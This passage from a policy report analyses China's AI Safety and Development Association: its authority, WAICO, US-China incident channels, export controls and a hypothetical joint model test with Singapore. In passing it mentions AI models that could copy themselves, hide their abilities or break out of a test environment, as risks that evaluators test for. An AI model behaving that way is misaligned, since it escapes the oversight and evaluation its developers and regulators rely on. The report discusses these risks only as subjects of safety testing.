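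Neither government has explained most of these steps. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. China's network emergency centre, CNCERT, would be an obvious candidate to staff the channel because it already handles cyber incidents. TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI security incidents could help officials decide what to report.

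The association has no known role in either the dialogue or the channel. Its members could still become important if the two countries compare their methods for testing models before release. Trade negotiators cannot explain how to measure self-replication, so the Chinese side would need specialists from an institution such as Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT. These specialists could attend as government advisers without using the association's name.

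### Unofficial dialogues

Experts who do not represent their governments have met far more regularly than officials have. The best-known of these meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua holds its own talks with American think tanks. Association members supply many of the Chinese participants, who usually attend under the name of their own institution.

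Such meetings are useful for trying out ideas that no government has approved. At a WAIC session in July 2026, speakers noted that countries with very different laws can settle cross-border lawsuits because they have rules about whose law applies. They argued that AI safety could work similarly. China and the United States would not need the same rules if they agreed on a vocabulary for incidents, a format for reports and a threshold for urgent ones.

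They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and manoeuvres to prevent collisions. Graylin considers this session the week's best case for cooperation. The precedent is encouraging because the two navies remained adversaries, but they could see each other's ships, and China and the United States cannot easily see inside each other's laboratories.

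Lack of trust is the main obstacle to cooperation. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese participants were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several also said that AI diplomacy lacks a figure like Henry Kissinger, with standing in both capitals. Unofficial experts can help governments understand each other, but they cannot guarantee US compliance.

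### What WAICO is for

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is an intergovernmental organisation independent of the UN, although UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the signing and the agreement invokes the UN Charter. No major Western democracy signed. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Ethiopia and Cameroon.

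China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) says the agreement requires WAICO to promote international cooperation on AI and guide its development in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". That mandate is broad enough to include safety testing, but Graylin expects WAICO to concentrate on training people and helping developing countries get access to computing power and data.

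Xi's speech the next day supports that expectation. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. He also announced AI application centres with six regional and multilateral groups, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. These are China's own promises, and the ministry's account does not assign any of them to WAICO.

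WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai, but little else about its secretariat is public. Neither China Daily nor the foreign ministry named a secretary-general or described the staff or budget when they announced the founding. These details matter because WAICO would need engineers, not just diplomats, to run tests.

Observers disagree about whether WAICO competes with the UN. Some think China wants to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others think WAICO could work with the UN, because its programme closely matches the global AI fund that Guterres has proposed. Graylin thinks the first group is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do, and therefore recommends that Western countries take part as observers.

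Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, is more sceptical about WAICO's prospects. In DigiChina's forum on the conference, she describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI systems. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies were not particularly successful. She thinks WAICO's offer is more attractive than most because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models, but she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she is convinced.

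### Whether WAICO will replace the association

Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that WAICO would replace the association as China's main body for AI safety governance. The prediction looks half right. WAICO has become the institution that China's leaders promote, with a keynote from Xi and a signature from the foreign minister, neither of which the association has had. But WAICO is poorly suited to most of the work the association was set up to do.

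As an organisation of states, WAICO can take decisions in its members' names. Its members could agree on a common safety standard, require it when their governments buy AI systems, and pay for a shared testing centre. The association could only recommend these steps. Governments such as those of Ethiopia and Kazakhstan also have good reason to prefer an organisation in which they have a seat to a Chinese network in which they are guests.

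The association can meet people whom WAICO cannot easily reach. Officials from countries that would hesitate to join a Chinese-led organisation can attend an evening seminar without making a political commitment, and several did so at WAIC, two days after the signing. The association's members also have technical knowledge. If Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a popular open model could copy itself, a researcher there could, within days, show a colleague in London how to repeat the test. WAICO would first have to decide whether the matter fell within its remit, and 29 governments might not agree.

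So WAICO and the association are more likely to divide the work than to compete for it, with WAICO dealing mainly with developing countries and the association with foreign safety institutes. WAICO would be a real threat to replace the association if it hired a strong technical staff and Western countries began to send it observers. The association could also lose influence without being replaced, because foreign institutes can approach its members directly, as Singapore has approached BAAI.

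### Whether countries could accept each other's test results

Several Chinese experts want countries to recognise each other's safety tests. Zhou Bowen and participants in the association's July 2026 meeting have raised the idea. At WAIC, several people suggested an international standard for safety evaluation to Graylin without being asked. It would be modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, perhaps with a link to the UN.

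Mutual recognition is common for ordinary products. A laboratory in one country tests an electrical appliance, and another country accepts the certificate instead of repeating the test. For an AI model, two countries would first have to agree on the exact version, the questions or tasks, the tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. Each would then test the model, and they would compare results until the remaining differences were small. Neither country could reasonably rely on the other's result before then.

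China and the United States are a long way from this. China's compulsory tests mainly measure whether a chatbot avoids forbidden content, and a foreign government would have no use for that result. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are much closer to those run in London and Washington, but no Chinese regulator requires them. Even testers who agree on a score may disagree about what it means, as the laboratory's and Concordia AI's results on biology showed.

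Recognition also depends on honest reporting, and a government might be tempted to approve a national champion's model. Open models are the sensible place to start because the other country can download them and repeat the tests, which lowers this risk.

Some Chinese developers told Graylin that American limits on chips leave them with less computing power for safety testing, and that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. This is probably partly true, since thoroughly evaluating an agent can be expensive. But the argument also suits companies that want the chips for other reasons, and Graylin found that these laboratories mostly treated safety as a matter of following the rules.

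### How the Entity List affects cooperation

BAAI, one of the association's eight members, has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since March 2025. The list includes foreign organisations that the department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The department linked BAAI to China's military modernisation, and BAAI objected to the listing.

A company or institute needs a licence to send a listed organisation any item covered by American export rules, including equipment, software and technical knowledge. The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States, so a testing institute in Singapore could need a licence to pass on an American product. The rules do not cover research or software that is already public.

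| Activity with BAAI | Does it normally need an American licence? |
|---|---|
| Attending a meeting or discussing published research | No |
| Downloading and testing its open models | No |
| Sharing open-source testing software such as Inspect | No |
| Sharing an unpublished American testing tool | Usually |
| Supplying American chips or servers | Yes |

The rules also exempt some less sensitive technology that participants share while developing technical standards. Together, these exemptions allow most of what a first joint test would require, provided the testers use public software and an open model. Confidential information is harder to share under the rules, such as a warning that includes details of how an unreleased American model broke out of its test environment.

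The listing probably discourages more cooperation than it forbids. A university's lawyers may find it easier to turn down a meeting than to check every slide. A foreign institute that sends the association a restricted file also has to know which of the eight members will receive it, so dealing directly with an unlisted member is simpler.

The request that Graylin and colleagues heard most often in Shanghai was for removal from American lists. The people who raised it were mainly thinking of companies, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. Graylin favours a trial removal of a few less sensitive firms, which Washington could reverse if China did not respond. The objection is that China would receive real technology in exchange for goodwill. BAAI's alleged military link would make it a difficult candidate, although cooperating with it on safety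 testing is easier to justify than cooperating with an online retailer.

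## How much authority does the association hold beyond its members?

The China AI Safety and Development Association can bring people together, and it has a plausible claim to represent China to foreign AI safety institutes. There is no public evidence that it can compel a company, test a model with its own staff, or overrule a member. Several of its leaders are influential, but most of their influence comes from other posts.

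### The evidence for each kind of authority

A body can have one kind of authority without the others, so it helps to check them separately.

| Kind of authority | What would show it | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to compel | A law or regulation that names the association, or an order that a company had to obey | None known; in July 2026 the association described itself as a "collaborative network" |
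| Its own staff, money and access to models | A payroll, a budget, or an agreement with a developer | AI Frontiers found no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025; no access agreement is known |
| Power to decide against a member | A voting rule, or a decision that a member opposed and had to accept | Geopolitechs found no secretariat or executive body in early 2025; no such decision is known |
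| Mandate to represent China | A government document that appoints it, or officials who refer foreign counterparts to it | An official confirmed government support in July 2025; no published mandate is known |
| Power to convene and set agendas | Events that senior people attend, and topics that others later take up | More than 70 people attended its closed-door meeting in July 2026 |

Some of these gaps are stronger evidence than others. A legal power over companies would have to be public for companies to obey it, so the lack of any such law is strong evidence that the association has no such power. But a two-person secretariat or a private understanding between members could exist without outsiders noticing, and the last known check on staff and money is more than a year old.

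The association would find it especially hard to get access to unreleased models. In the 2026 conference report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that even Shanghai AI Laboratory, the association's strongest testing member, has the legal authority to demand such models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Baidu. He also sees little sign that the laboratory's results automatically affect regulatory approval.

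The lack of a way to settle disagreements between members also matters in practice. On cyber risks, for example, Shanghai AI Laboratory's green ratings looked far more reassuring than CAICT's results for coding models. A foreign official who asked the association about these risks in Chinese models could get two different answers, and nobody there is known to have the power to reconcile them.

The association's claim to represent China is narrow. Its website, as DigiChina quoted it in February 2025, refers to "dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world". Official delegations have never depended on it. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation at the Paris summit where the association launched, and Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the one in New Delhi a year later. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee,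 2026) describes the US-China dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as agreements between governments too.

The New Delhi side event on frontier AI safety is a fairer test, because it fell within the association's stated purpose. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, the Tsinghua researcher who attended had joined the government delegation as an expert. In this case, at least, the government could use Tsinghua's expertise without going through the association.

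The strongest evidence is for the association's power to convene, since the July 2026 meeting attracted foreign officials as well as academics. It is harder to show that the association sets anyone's agenda. The maturity model presented at that meeting, for instance, matched a priority that TC260 had already announced.

### Where a network's authority can come from

Scholars of public management have studied how independent organisations govern themselves as a group. Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance*, define a network as three or more legally independent organisations that work towards a common goal as well as their own. Such a network is not a legal entity, and its members follow its rules voluntarily. Its authority has to come from its members or from outside, and Provan and Kenis distinguish three forms:

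- Shared governance: The members make decisions together, on a roughly equal footing. The network has only as much authority as they agree to give it, and no single body represents it as a whole.
- Lead organisation: One member coordinates all the main activities and key decisions, and sometimes pays for the administration. The network relies on that member's money and reputation. A hospital often plays this part in a local health network.
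- Network administrative organisation: A separate body exists only to govern the network. The members may create it, or a government may impose it. It can be a single coordinator or an office with a director, staff and board.

They argue that the best form of governance depends on four conditions: how widely members trust each other, how many members there are, how far they agree on goals, and how much the work requires skills from the network as a whole. Shared governance should work best when trust is widespread, agreement is strong and the joint work is simple. They suggest it suits networks of fewer than six to eight organisations. A lead organisation can manage with less trust and agreement. A separate body should do better when there are many members and the work is closely connected, or when an outside funder makes heavy demands.

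These are reasonable predictions, but the evidence for them is limited. A 2023 review by van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, *Modes of network governance revisited*, screened 1,357 articles that cited the theory and kept 184 empirical ones. It concluded that the field still lacked systematic evidence about which form works under which conditions. Most of the studies were case studies, 77 per cent used data from a single point in time, and the countries studied most were largely in Europe and North America. The theory is therefore more useful for describing the association than for predicting its success. In China, the party or a ministry could also change any arrangement the members had made among themselves.

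### Is Tsinghua the lead organisation?

Tsinghua University does the most visible work, as the association's contact point and a regular host of its events. Its Institute for AI International Governance publishes the fullest accounts of the association's activities. Under the theory, outsiders will generally accept only a lead organisation as the representative of a whole network. Tsinghua is well suited to that role because foreign universities and officials already know it.

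But Tsinghua does not seem to coordinate the association's main activities and decisions as a lead organisation would. CAICT led the work on the company commitments, and Shanghai AI Laboratory chooses and runs its own tests. There is no sign that Tsinghua distributes money or assigns work to either of them. The association fits best between the first two forms. Provan and Kenis allow for such a mix, in which one organisation takes on some of the governing tasks and leaves the rest to the other members. Tsinghua handles meetings and foreign contacts.

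China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a clearer example of a network with a lead organisation. CAICT acts as its secretariat and runs its tests. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* names a former vice minister of industry as chair of the alliance's strategic committee. A serving deputy director-general from the same ministry attended the plenary on 3 February 2026. The alliance cannot compel companies either, but they know whom to contact there, what they will be asked to do and which ministry is paying attention.

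Judged by the four conditions, the association looks better suited to seminars than to joint testing. Eight members is at or just beyond the upper limit for shared governance. Trust is probably uneven, because some members recently competed to become China's AI safety institute, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) both build models. CCID's main interest is industrial growth. Members can still hold events together, but a joint testing programme would require them to agree on methods, divide the work and accept each other's results. The association has held several events but has run no known joint tests. This fits the theory, although a lack of money could explain it equally well.

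A strong hub also has drawbacks. Provan and Kenis warn that a network may exist "in name only" if its members see little benefit in working together, and that members can feel left out when someone else deals with the outside world. Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own international ambitions and may prefer to build its own relationships with foreign institutes, each of which would weaken the association's claim to be the single point of contact.

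### Britain, Canada, France and India

The table sets the association beside the British institute and the three other networks that Singer and colleagues identify.

| Body | Form | Who gave it its task | Where its capacity lies | Founding member of the international network, November 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | New government body | British government | In the institute: about £50 million a year at its founding and more than 100 full-time staff (figures from June 2025) | Yes |
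| Canada's institute | Network | Canadian government | In existing organisations | Yes |
| France's institute (INESIA) | Network | French government | In existing organisations | Yes |
| India's institute | Network | Indian government | In existing organisations | No |
| The association | Network of eight | Its leaders and an official cite government support; no published mandate | In its eight members | No |

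The association differs from the British institute mainly in capacity. The British institute has its own engineers and can redirect their work at short notice, while the association would have to ask a member to lend it engineers.

The association mostly lacks a clear public mandate compared with the other three networks. The French government announced France's institute, so a foreign official can ask that government what the institute may agree to. No Chinese department has publicly taken responsibility for the association or said what the association could promise on China's behalf.

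A body can represent a government without testing models. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* gives the example of the European Union's AI Office, which has regulatory powers and does almost no research, yet has represented the EU at meetings of AI safety institutes. The association's lack of laboratories is therefore less of an obstacle to diplomacy than uncertainty about who backs it.

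The association's stated concerns are closer to those of the first institutes than the French and Indian institutes' were. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither country discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. The association's founding document, released a month later, referred to existential risks. The association is unusually concerned with extreme risks, but it has less means of acting on that concern than most such bodies.

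### A foreign institute asks for a joint test

Suppose Singapore's AI safety institute writes to the association to propose a joint test of whether a Chinese model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. The table shows who would probably control each step.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to the test | A member with suitable testers, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory | That member, or the government body that oversees it |
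| Obtain an open model | Anyone | Nobody, once the model is public |
| Obtain a closed model | Its developer | The developer or the Chinese state |
| Run the test | Engineers from the member and from Singapore | Either institution; also Washington, if the work involves giving BAAI restricted American tools |
| Pay | Each institution, for its own staff and computing | Whoever funds that institution |
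| Publish separate results | Each institution | Its own government, and the developer if an access agreement allows this |
| Publish a joint report | Both institutions together | Either institution, and anyone who can block its separate results |

The letter would go to Tsinghua, where someone would have to decide which member to forward it to. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most relevant cyber tests, CAICT has tested coding models, and BAAI has already worked with Singapore. Nothing public suggests that Tsinghua could require any of them to accept. The member that did the work would probably sign the final agreement, since the association has no known executive who could sign for all eight.

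If the model is open, the two teams only need to agree on a method, run the test on their own computers and compare results. They could start with Inspect, the British testing software that Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses. Such a test would fit well with Andrew Yao's remarks at the July 2026 meeting. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, he said that trust in AI safety should come from open methods, shared standards and "reproducible evaluations".

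A closed model is much harder to evaluate. Triolo points out that a thorough evaluation requires more than sending questions to a public service. Testers may need checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), data on the model's internal activity and details of its design. A developer such as Alibaba could reasonably refuse to give these to Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds competing models. A neutral tester would have a better chance of getting them, but the association has no testers of its own.

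The state could also refuse. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. They also describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned, so a refusal by DeepSeek might be hard to distinguish from one by the government. CAC could obtain some of the information through its inspection powers, but using them to benefit a foreign institute would require a political decision.

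Publication would be the most delicate step if a leading Chinese model did badly. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published poor results for named Chinese models before, but it has not had to co-sign them with a foreign government's institute, and its funders might view a joint finding differently. Singapore could still publish its own results for an open model if the Chinese side withdrew.

The association has no formal veto at any of these steps, and the test could go ahead without it, but its leaders could influence the outcome informally. If Yao and Xue Lan supported the proposal, a cautious laboratory director might be more willing to accept, and if they opposed it, few members would want to proceed. An introduction from Tsinghua could also save a foreign institute months of finding out whom to ask. Institutes that already know the members need this help less, and the British institute has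 contacted Chinese organisations itself.

### Does the association matter?

One view is that the association is a label for institutions that act alone. Soon after the launch, Geopolitechs questioned how much a list of leading institutes would matter without an agenda, powers or resources. Much of what has happened since supports this view. Members still publish tests under their own names, and there is no publicly known decision by the association that a member had to follow. In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged that the association had taken "little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world.

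The association also leaves out important parts of China's AI safety work. Triolo describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while Beijing works out which risks matter and how to govern them. Zeng Yi's municipal institute contributes to Beijing's part with ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that extends to catastrophic risks. Neither that institute nor TC260, the committee that writes the standards, is a member. A foreign official who spoke only to the association would therefore miss TC260, although some of the committee's leaders would be present.

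The association could still have influence that no single member has, because of its leaders, its state backing and its role as a single point of contact for foreigners. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai help lead WG9, and Xue advises the State Council. If a foreign institute explained at an association meeting how to detect a model that hides its abilities, Zhou's laboratory could try the method, WG9 could propose a standard based on it, and CAICT could add it to its benchmark and recruit companies for the test. Xue could explain to senior officials why the work was worth doing.

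Each of these steps is realistic, but there is no public case of all of them happening. The Chinese part of the chain also works without the association, since Zhou and Wei already meet in WG9, which can draft a standard. The association mainly adds the foreign institute and the Tsinghua scholars. That is still useful, because a visiting scientist has no obvious reason to present new research to a standards committee that deals mostly with cybersecurity.

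Singer and colleagues take a position between these views, expecting the association to matter mostly through its members, whose experts gained political standing from the successful launch. This is hard to test because Zhou and Wei, who received their WG9 posts thirteen months after the launch, would have been strong candidates anyway as the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory and a senior expert from CAICT.

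Triolo thinks foreigners may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He notes that Beijing spreads responsibility for AI safety over overlapping institutions, as it does in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. This arrangement helps explain why the association has so little power of its own. It does not show that the institutions together can do what the British institute does, and Triolo says China has yet to combine their strengths into a trusted, independent national testing body.

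On this evidence, the association has modest influence over foreign contacts. The claim that it changes decisions inside China is unproven. Supporters of that claim are right that influence does not require formal powers, but they would need to show at least one rule, test or company decision that changed because of the association.

### What would probably have happened without it

Provan and Kenis call a network effective when it achieves something its members could not normally have achieved alone. Most of the association's achievements look smaller by this measure.

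The clearest thing the association has done is probably to end, at least abroad, the competition among Chinese groups to be recognised as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Tsinghua's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute could not so easily have claimed that title by themselves, though they could have organised a side event in Paris without the association. The founding proposals could also have appeared under another name, as in 2024, when Xue led the drafting of a paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good.

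The association's influence on the July 2025 session at the World AI Conference is harder to judge. Most of the foreign speakers might have come anyway, since Yao and his colleagues already knew many of them and Shanghai hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety that same month. But a joint request from eight institutions with state backing was probably more persuasive than a request from one university. The association may well be the reason the session was a plenary rather than a smaller forum.

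The association contributed least to the company commitments, since CAICT could have published almost the same text through the industry alliance. Of those commitments, the new promise to take part in international cooperation is the most likely to reflect the association's interests.

Tsinghua could have hosted the July 2026 meeting alone, since three of its institutes helped to organise it. But some foreign officials may have found it easier to justify meeting China's declared counterpart to their own institutes than attending another university seminar. If so, the association's name attracted a few important guests, which matters for a body whose main purpose is to talk to them. No public evidence shows that a foreign institute changed its plans as a result.

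### Changes that would create real authority

A small secretariat would be the easiest improvement. A director and two or three staff could answer proposals, keep track of promises and tell a foreign institute within a week which member would handle its request. Provan and Kenis note that even a single coordinator can fill this role. Singer and colleagues suggest that the secretariat could include the Tsinghua figures, which would be quick to arrange. Drawing staff from several members would make it harder for the others to see the association as a Tsinghua project.

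The secretariat would also need rules. For instance, the members could agree that a majority may publish a joint assessment and that any member who disagrees may add its reasons. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT would then have to explain in one document any differences between their results, and foreign readers would know which conclusions the group supported. The members could adopt such a rule without changing the law.

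A public mandate would have to come from the government. A short notice from the State Council or a ministry could name the association as China's representative to foreign safety institutes and list what it may agree to, such as joint tests of open models. The association's position would then be similar to that of the French and Indian networks. The notice would also reveal which department was responsible, and rival ministries might prefer to leave that question open.

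Guaranteed access to models would change the association the most. The government could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release, or companies could sign voluntary agreements. Either way, the association would need testers whom developers trusted with their secrets. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills but competes with the companies, so the association would probably have to hire its own team or borrow staff under strict confidentiality rules. It would then become a separate administrative body with a technical department, which is much closer to the British approach.

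Access alone would not let the association stop a dangerous release. Either a regulator would have to refuse approval until the model passed the test, or the association would need the legal power to block releases itself. The first is more likely, because CAC already reviews public AI services and has little reason to give up that role.

More authority could make some of the association's work harder. Foreign officials can attend its meetings partly because attending commits them to very little. If the association became part of a ministry and gained access to companies' unreleased models, other governments would look more closely at what their staff shared with it, and American restrictions might cause more difficulty. A secretariat with a mandate limited to joint tests of open models would avoid most of these problems, and it would not need a new law or access to developers' secrets.
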